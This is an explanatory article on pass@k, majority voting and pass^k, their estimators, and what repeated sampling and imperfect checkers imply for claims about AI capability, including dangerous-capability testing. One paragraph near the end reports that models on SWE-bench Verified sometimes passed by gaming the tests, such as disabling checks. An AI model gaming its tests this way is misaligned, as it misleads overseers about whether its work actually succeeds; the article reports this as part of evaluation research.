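# Pass@k, majority voting and pass^k as standards for whether an AI capability exists

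## What the metrics count and how they are computed

Pass@k, majority voting and pass^k are rules for scoring an AI system that attempts the same task several times. Under pass@k (read "pass at k"), a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under majority voting, only the most common final answer among the k attempts counts. Under pass^k (read "pass hat k"), a task counts as solved only if all k attempts succeed. Researchers apply these rules mostly to language models, on test sets of programming, mathematics and customer-service tasks. The same system can score close to 100% under one rule and close to zero under another, and people who claim that a model "can do" something often don't say which rule they mean.

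An attempt here means one complete run of the system on a task. Each run starts with no memory of earlier runs and ends in one scored result.

### Why attempts differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next probabilities from the text with that token added. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

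Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, which in theory should make them identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The differences came from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment, and occasionally the change is enough to make a different token the highest-scoring one. When the company used routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were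 identical.

A difference this small can decide whether a task succeeds, especially for agents, language models that work through many steps and use tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. In one pair of runs, again at temperature 0, a Qwen model had to add a method to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and resolved the issue.

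The success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. It depends on the model's settings and surrounding software as well as the model itself. For example, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 31.4% of the issues on average at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Pass@k, majority voting and pass^k give different scores only because p is between 0 and 1 for some tasks. On a perfectly repeatable system, every p would be either 0 or 1, and all three scores would be the same.

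### The measures and where they came from

Pass@1 is the success rate averaged over all tasks in a test. It is what people usually mean by a model's score, though most papers estimate it from a single run per task, which is unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times and found that the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

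The formulas for pass@k and pass^k follow from p by school probability, as long as the attempts are independent. If one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and all k succeed with probability p^k. So:

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. The notation pass^k can mislead, because the metric raises each task's success rate to the power k and then averages the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a different number, often by a wide margin.

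The idea of pass@k predates the name. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. It reported a "success rate at B", the share of programs the system got right within B trials, where each trial meant compiling a candidate program and running it on some tests. The system succeeded on 44.7% of programs with 100 trials, compared with about 25% when it used only its top-ranked translation. The trials were not independent, because the system tried candidates in order of estimated probability and used compiler errors to steer away from lines that had caused trouble. It also had to submit one final program, which it chose using public tests and which then had to pass hidden tests too.

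*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure, which it called pass@k and credited to Kulal and colleagues, and applied it to independent attempts. The paper tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with about eight automatic checks each. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts (72.3% in the paper's detailed results).

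Three of those problems show how k affects the results. Codex had a success rate of 0.9 on writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 on one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that unscrambles a string whose letters have moved around in groups of three. Given 100 independent attempts at each problem, Codex is practically certain to succeed at least once on the first two and has a 39% chance of doing so on the third. Its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 35% on the first problem and practically zero on the other two.

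Chen and colleagues noted that pass@k assumes an oracle that picks a correct attempt out of the k whenever there is one. Their results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with some further training, show how much the oracle raises the score. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the winner. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%.

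The best sampling temperature for pass@k depends on k. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which can help when k is large because only one attempt has to succeed. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@1 and pass@100 scores reported side by side may therefore come from the same model at different temperatures.

Google researchers introduced majority voting a year later, under the name self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many responses to the same question and kept only the most common final answer. Papers label the resulting score maj@k or cons@k. The method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% with a single run at temperature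 0 to 74.4% with 40 attempts per question. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even varied ones, tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method needs answers that can be compared, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so a plain vote over whole programs doesn't work unless someone first defines when two programs agree.

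Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the newest of the measures, in *τ-bench*, a test in which an agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell from about 61% at k = 1 to about 25% at k = 8. They reasoned that pass@k suits work like programming, where good tests exist and the aim is to find a solution, whereas a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time.

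### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a record of n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. The crudest method is to run exactly k attempts and check whether any succeeded, which is right on average but very noisy. Another method substitutes the observed rate c/n for p and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory could improve its apparent score just by running more attempts.

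Their own estimator works by counting subsets. Treat the n recorded attempts as a pool and imagine drawing k of them at random, without putting any back. There are C(n,k) possible draws, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Of these, C(n−c,k) consist entirely of failures. The chance of drawing at least one success is therefore:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

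If the pool has fewer than k failures, every draw contains a success, so the estimate is 1. The final score is the average over tasks.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment it would average out at exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The reason is simple enough. Any k attempts from the pool are k independent attempts, so each possible draw gives a fair though crude reading, and the formula averages the readings over all draws. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the estimate in the same way, as the chance that a random subset of size k contains a success. Chen and colleagues prove the point with algebra. The probability of exactly i successes in n attempts is C(n,i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Multiply it by the share of draws that would then contain only failures, C(n−i,k) / C(n,k), and use the identity

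C(n,i) × C(n−i,k) / C(n,k) = C(n−k,i)

Summing over i leaves (1 − p)^k times the total probability of all possible outcomes of n − k attempts, which is 1. So the expected share of all-failure draws is (1 − p)^k, which is the probability that k attempts all fail.

For pass^k the argument is the same with success and failure swapped. C(c,k) of the draws consist entirely of successes, and Yao and colleagues accordingly use:

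estimate of pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

In an invented example, a model attempts a mathematics problem ten times and succeeds three times. For k = 3, there are C(10,3) = 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. Seven attempts failed, so C(7,3) = 35 of these choices contain only failures, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one choice contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, a little under 1%.

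| Problem | Successes in 10 | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Vote over all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 60% | 97% | 17% | right |
| Second | 3 | 30% | 71% | 1% | right (wrong answers scattered) |
| Third | 1 | 10% | 30% | 0% | wrong (wrong answers agree) |
| Average | | 33% | 66% | 6% | 67% |

The result of a majority vote also depends on how often each wrong answer occurs, which the success counts don't show. On the first problem, the correct answer wins with six of the ten votes. On the second, the three correct answers win if no wrong answer appears more than twice, but lose if four of the seven failures give the same number. On the third, nine identical wrong answers outvote the correct one. The same thirty attempts give a pass@10 of 100%, because every problem has at least one success, and a pass^10 of 0%, because no problem has ten.

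The shortcut with c/n would have given 62% for pass@3 instead of 66%, and 8% for pass^3 instead of 6%. It understates pass@k and overstates pass^k, which makes a system look more consistent than it is. For the third problem, which has only one recorded success, the shortcut gives a 0.1% chance of three successes. Both the shortcut and the unbiased formula are in use, so anyone comparing pass^k figures between papers has to check which one produced them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business workflows with 20 attempts per task, gives both formulas for pass^k.

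An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If the single success on the third problem had failed, its pass@1 would have dropped from 10% to 0%, and its pass@10 from 100% to 0%. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models 80 times on each question of four mathematics competitions and checked how many runs it took for the ranking of the models to settle. On one competition, rankings by pass@k needed about 70 runs on average, and rankings by average accuracy about 44. This comparison favors average accuracy, because the reference ranking was itself average accuracy over all 80 runs, and pass@k differs from it partly because it measures something else. Pass@k estimates are still noisy when k is close to n, though, and the researchers' advice to publish an uncertainty interval with every score, and to declare no winner while the intervals overlap, applies to any of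 these metrics. They also criticized pass@k for lacking an exact formula for its variance, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* has since provided.

Chen and colleagues took n = 200 for values of k up to 100, so n was always at least twice k. Agents cost far more to run, and n is often 10 or 20. The formulas hold when n counts independent attempts by the same model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on the reliability and security of code-writing agents, criticizes evaluators who instead count the test cases that a single program passes and enter those counts into the formula as though each test were a fresh attempt. This produces a number that looks like a pass@k score but doesn't measure pass@k.

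### What an average hides

Suppose model A succeeds half the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Their ordinary scores are the same, because both have a pass@1 of 50%.

Pass@8 and pass^8 cannot be calculated from pass@1 alone, because two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely on both. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, while model B always solves half the tasks and always fails the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Model A fails all eight attempts at a task with probability 1/256, so its pass@8 is 99.6%. It succeeds on all eight with the same probability, so its pass^8 is 0.4%. Model B scores 50% on both metrics, and would at any k, because it gets the same result on every attempt. Model A can therefore do nearly all the tasks if judged by pass@8 and almost none if judged by pass^8,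 while model B can do half by either metric.

Actual systems fall between models A and B. For an agent built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent were like model A, with a 34.4% success rate on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it were like model B, both would be 34.4%. So the agent solves some tasks almost every time, almost never solves a large group of others, and solves the rest on some attempts but not on others.

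### The threshold curve

Models A and B differ in how their success rates are distributed over the tasks, which can be shown as a curve. The curve plots G(τ), the share of tasks whose success rate is at least τ, for every threshold τ from 0 to 1. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure as Cover@τ in an earlier *Beyond Pass@k* and used it to compare methods of training models to reason. The curve starts at 1, since every task has a success rate of at least 0, and never rises as τ increases. Model A's curve stays at 1 up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to 0. Model B's curve drops to 0.5 just above τ = 0 and stays there up to τ = 1.

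Both pass@k and pass^k are averages of this curve, with different weights. Take a single task with success rate p. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^k equals zero when p is zero, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). Adding up the slope from 0 to p gives the expression back:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The integral may as well run all the way to 1, provided that one multiplies the weight by a switch that equals 1 while τ is at most p and 0 beyond it. Now average over the tasks. The weight is the same for every task, and the average of the switches is the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, which is G(τ). Hence:

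pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Dragoi and colleagues prove this much. The matching result for pass^k takes the same steps. The expression p^k also equals zero when p is zero, and its slope is kτ^(k−1), so:

pass^k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of kτ^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Each set of weights adds up to 1, so both metrics are weighted averages of the curve's height. At k = 1 both sets of weights are flat, and pass@1 is the area under the curve. A and B tie at k = 1 because their curves have the same area, one half, despite their different shapes. As k rises, the weight shifts toward the left end of the curve for pass@k and toward the right end for pass^k. At k = 8, 83% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2 for pass@8 and above 0.8 for pass^8. At k = 100, half of the weight in pass@100 falls on thresholds below 0.007, so the score is close to the share of tasks on which the model succeeds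 at least about one time in a hundred.

If one model's curve lies above another's at every threshold, that model scores higher on both pass@k and pass^k for every k. The two metrics can rank a pair of models differently only if the models' curves cross, as those of A and B do at τ = 0.5.

The curve is no easier to measure than the scores computed from it. Evaluators have to estimate each task's success rate from c/n, and a task with a true rate of 5% will show no successes in ten attempts about 60% of the time. A small number of attempts therefore gives the least information about the left end of the curve, where pass@k at large k gets nearly all its weight.

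### Why success rates don't settle a vote

Majority voting has no weight function of this kind, except in one special case. If a "majority" has to be more than half of all attempts, then with enough attempts the vote succeeds on tasks with a success rate above 0.5 and fails on those below, so Dragoi and colleagues treat this strict version as the value of the threshold curve at τ = 0.5. The usual version, used by Wang and colleagues, takes the most common answer whether or not it reaches half. The success rate needed to win the vote then varies from task to task, depending on how the wrong answers are spread.

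Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Pass@k and pass^k are then fixed for every k, however the wrong answers are distributed, but the result of a majority vote depends on that distribution. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, each appears 10% of the time, so the correct answer is the most common and the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. If one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, that probability approaches 0.

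*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that, as attempts accumulate, the majority vote settles on the mode, the single answer the model is most likely to give. The score on a whole test therefore approaches the share of tasks on which the mode is correct. If the mode is wrong but the model has a small chance of answering correctly, the accuracy of the vote falls towards 0 while the chance of at least one success rises towards 1. Descriptions of voting often leave this out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly gives the 30% case with scattered errors as one that voting can rescue, but it also lists steady improvement with more attempts as a property of voting. More attempts improve the vote on questions whose most common answer is correct and make it worse on the others, so the average rises on a benchmark with enough questions of the first kind.

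The share of votes the correct answer needs also depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so the correct one needs more than half the votes. On a question with a free numerical answer, it may win with a tenth of the votes if the errors are varied enough. Model A, which has a success rate of exactly 0.5 on every task, could therefore score almost anywhere between 50% and 100%. If it gives at least two different wrong answers to each question, it gets every task right with enough votes. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the votes split evenly and it gets about half of the tasks right, the same as model B.

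## The case for counting any success

The any-success standard, which underlies pass@k, credits a system with a capability if at least one of its attempts succeeds. The argument for it is that one correct result shows the system can do the task, as when a model writes a valid proof after many failed attempts. A failure shows much less, because the next attempt might have succeeded. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a study of models shrunk by removing parts of them, accordingly uses pass@k with many attempts to probe the range of problems a model can solve. It adds that successes not observed in testing may be rare rather than impossible.

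There is also a practical argument for users who have a checker, meaning anything that can tell a correct result from a wrong one without already holding the answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. These users can discard failed attempts automatically, losing only money and time. Someone who needs one proof and pays for 1,000 attempts gets a proof whether one attempt worked or 900 did. On this view, a low success rate only makes each success more expensive, so a user with a 1% success rate pays for about 100 attempts per success.

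Taken literally, this standard would count almost any model as capable of almost anything. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. The standard therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and the claim that a model can do something is incomplete without that number.

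### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues measured how much models gain from a large number of attempts on five sets of tasks: 128 word problems from GSM8K, 128 generally harder problems from MATH, 130 problems from MiniF2F that require a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step), competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues that each require changes to a single file. Two Llama-3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each GitHub issue, where one attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

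Coverage, the paper's name for pass@k, rose smoothly on all five tasks. GPT-4o beat all three models on every task when each had one attempt, but all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

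Repeated sampling was also cheap. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue with the same surrounding software solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Very small models gained the most in relative terms. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses at a numerical answer. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But no Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters, solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. So the any-success standard still separates models from one another at practical numbers of attempts.

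The researchers fitted a formula to the curves:

log(c) ≈ a·k^b, or equivalently c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Both a and b are negative when coverage rises with k. At k = 1 the logarithm of coverage is a, and as k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. A curve through just the two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% and 56%, has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five attempts, not far from the 29.6% the researchers measured. The formula fits most of their curves well but some poorly, especially on the Lean proofs.

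Coverage rises slowly and steadily with more attempts, even though the chance of failing every time on any single task, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower rise of the average to a long tail of problems with very low success rates. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks have a success rate below about 1/k, so coverage depends on how many such tasks there are.

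Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact relationship. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1), for some positive number α. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and

∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−kp) p^(α−1) dp = Γ(α) k^(−α)

where Γ(α) doesn't depend on k. The unsolved share therefore falls as a power of k. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many attempts to halve it.

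The tail of hard problems also makes a large difference at small budgets. By Iyengar's figures, one of the Llama-3 models has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 MATH problems. Ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows why extending such a curve to predict a model's success with a million attempts requires an extra assumption. Pass@k is the average of a polynomial of degree k in p, so it depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. A test with n attempts per task can determine only the first n of these averages, however many tasks it contains. For k larger than n, the forecast depends on an assumption about the tail. After ten failures, a task that the model solves once in a million attempts can't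 be distinguished from one that it never solves.

### Finding the one success

Brown and colleagues computed coverage on GSM8K and MATH by comparing every attempt with the answer key. A user has no answer key, so they also tried three ways of choosing an answer without one: taking a majority vote, taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores.

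Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. All three selection methods leveled off at around 100 attempts, and the one that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. A user who relied on that method would have received a correct answer to about two in five problems, even though the attempts contained one for nearly every problem.

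Pass@k assumes an oracle that can identify a correct attempt. A user has one only when there is a checker, as there is for Lean proofs. This is the most important warning in the paper, and it comes from people who are enthusiastic about repeated attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* objects that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best output. This is a fair description of an engineer without good tests. At the 2024 prices above, an engineer with good tests would have done better to buy five attempts from the cheap model than one from an expensive model. For software work, the disagreement probably depends mostly on how often such tests exist.

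### Repeated tries with newer models

The models in *Large Language Monkeys* were weak by current standards, and a model that already succeeds on its first attempt has less to gain from a second. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the main experiment, six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 could each submit up to 999 answers within a single run. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct. Later submissions could build on earlier ones, so the attempts weren't independent and the scores aren't strictly pass@k, but the rule for giving credit is the same.

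Repeated submission raised the average score on all five tests. The gain over the first submission ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The models made 90% of the gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and within about a dozen on Humanity's Last Exam.

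In half of the runs, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. In the other half, they learned only that the system had saved their answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting again added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were correct and 9.3 when they weren't. Even the smaller gain somewhat overstates the models' ability, because any correct submission earned credit even though the model didn't know which one was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a medical test on which models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, models that found a correct solution kept it.

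For one part of their analysis, the same researchers used a stricter version of the any-success standard. They gave each model five runs per task under each feedback condition and counted a task as "unlocked" only if at least two runs succeeded, to rule out a lucky one-off. With five independent runs and a success rate of 1%, a model has a 4.9% chance of at least one success but only a 0.1% chance of at least two, so the stricter rule removes nearly all flukes. With a success rate of 20%, which is too high to be a fluke, the chances are 67% and 26%, so the stricter rule would miss the task about three times in four.

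More capable models don't always have higher coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes how training that raises pass@1 often lowers pass@k.

### Why tests for dangerous capabilities favor it

The any-success standard is most persuasive when the question is whether a model could help someone do harm. Someone trying to break into a system needs only one working method and can keep trying until one works. Suppose a model's pass@1 for finding a working attack is 1%. Its pass^8 is practically zero, but an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

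The two possible errors also have very different consequences. If evaluators credit a model with a dangerous capability that it barely has, its developer adds unnecessary safeguards. If they overlook a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model without safeguards, and attackers may be the first to notice the mistake.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends allowing many attempts when that is relevant to the threat model, and gives coding as an example. Someone searching for a flaw in a program on their own computer can fail many times without anyone knowing. But someone attacking a live company network may alert the defenders at the first failure, and someone making a chemical may have no safe way to tell a failed batch from a good one. In those cases, pass@k overstates the threat because it doesn't account for the consequences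 of failed attempts.

Where failures cost only money, evaluators can put a price on the capability instead of giving a yes or no. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at a limit of 50 million tokens. If one such run in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200, which would be a bargain for many attackers despite the low success rate.

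A test can miss a capability by stopping each attempt too early, just as it can by allowing too few attempts. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores kept rising with computing power, without a plateau.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide tells them to choose among pass@k, a majority vote and the average according to what they want to measure, and to document the choice. It doesn't recommend a number of attempts, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents.

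In practice, the numbers are small. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs per task in each condition. On a simulated company network, AISI gave several models about 15 runs with up to 10 million tokens and only five with up to 100 million. Numbers like these can easily miss a rare capability:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of seeing a success in 5 runs | In 15 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
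|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |

Five failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail too. There are good reasons to apply the any-success standard to dangerous capabilities, but tests usually include too few runs to apply it to capabilities with success rates of a few percent. The obvious explanation is cost, since 299 runs of a single task at $10 each cost about $3,000, and a test may cover dozens of tasks and several models.

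### When the checker makes mistakes

The argument so far depends on the checker being right. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong results, more attempts create more chances for a wrong result to pass, and one is enough for the task to count as solved.

Iyengar gives a formula for the damage. Let t be the probability that the checker accepts a correct result and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Any given attempt is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). Call the sum of the two s. The chance that the checker accepts at least one of k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and an accepted result is correct with probability tp/s. If the user picks an accepted result at random, then:

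chance of ending up with a correct result = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

As k grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches tp/s. No number of attempts can push it higher.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 2% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds at a task 50% of the time, an accepted result has a 98% chance of being correct. If it succeeds 1% of the time, that chance falls to 34%. After 500 attempts at the second task, the chance of at least one correct result is over 99%, but the accepted result a user picks is still wrong about two times in three. As a rule of thumb, an accepted result is more likely right than wrong only if the checker accepts wrong results at a lower rate than the model succeeds. The any-success standard therefore needs the most accurate checkers for the tasks where success is rarest, which are the tasks that distinguish it from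 the other standards.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, then ran every accepted program through a much larger set of tests to see whether it worked. One task, for example, was to keep only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

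The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. This qualifies Brown and colleagues' finding that weaker models overtook GPT-4o, at least for tasks whose tests miss as many errors as these did.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program, deducted between zero and eight for a wrong one that passed the tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if attempts were free. Further attempts did harm because only the hard tasks were still unsolved, and on those a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The effect was much weaker for some models than for others,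 and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Iyengar later found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This finding and that of Stroebl and colleagues can both be true, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose that the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With Iyengar's rates, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

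Language models do worse as checkers. Iyengar studied eight of them as judges of answers to 500 MATH problems. On average, they accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With such a judge, a model with a 1% success rate could deliver a correct answer at most about 2% of the time. Adding judges didn't help, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and taking a majority of nine verdicts improved the final results by up to 4.8 points.

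Even established benchmarks have faulty checkers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official solutions sorted the items, but some of the model's solutions didn't, and passed only when the order happened to be right. If a wrong or fragile program has a one-in-twenty chance of passing on a single attempt, at least one of 250 attempts will almost certainly pass. The researchers repeated their analysis without the flaky problems and got similar results, so flaky tests don't explain the rise from 15.9% to 56%.

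They also found errors that can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. On GSM8K, the larger Llama-3 model failed all 10,000 attempts at only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

Models can also exploit a checker. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records for cheating and found that in at least 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a model had succeeded by gaming the tests, for example by disabling checks that its program would have failed. This hardly affects the score at one attempt per task. But if such runs were spread evenly over the tasks, 250 attempts per task would produce at least one such run on 39% of tasks.

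None of this applies to a checker that never accepts a wrong result, so Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers. If a proof checker rejects some correct proofs, the user only needs more attempts. With f = 0, the ceiling in Iyengar's formula is 100% for any success rate above zero, so a machine-checked proof counts in full even if thousands of attempts failed before it.

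## The case for counting the answer the system settles on

The consensus standard credits a system with a capability only if the system can settle on a correct answer without seeing the answer key. Majority voting is the simplest way to do this. The argument for the standard is that a user who asks a chatbot for the value of an integral gets one answer and usually has no key. If three of 100 attempts would have been right but nothing distinguishes them from the rest, those three are of little use. Pass@k still counts the question as solved, because the evaluator has the key.

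Random guessing shows how pass@k and majority voting differ. Every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right number at least once in 1,000 attempts, but a majority vote over its guesses is right on only about one question in a thousand. On this view, choosing among the candidate answers is a large part of knowing the answer, and under pass@k the evaluator does the choosing.

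The two standards agree where a reliable checker exists, because a system that can run the checker can find a correct attempt and give it as its answer. They can disagree on the many questions for which nobody has such a checker.

### How self-consistency works

Self-consistency, the voting method that Wang and colleagues introduced, uses a prompt with a few worked examples (eight for most of the arithmetic tests). Each example shows step-by-step reasoning and ends with "The answer is" and a result. The model's responses end the same way, so a short program can extract the results and count the votes without processing the reasoning. The method needs no further training and no second model.

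Voting can beat a single run at temperature 0 because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The probability that a model gives an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the lines of reasoning that end in it. Suppose a model's most likely line of reasoning has a probability of 10% and ends in 26, while 30 others, each with a probability of 2%, end in 18. If the run at temperature 0 follows the most likely line, it always answers 26. Sampled responses answer 18 about 60% of the time, so the vote picks 18.

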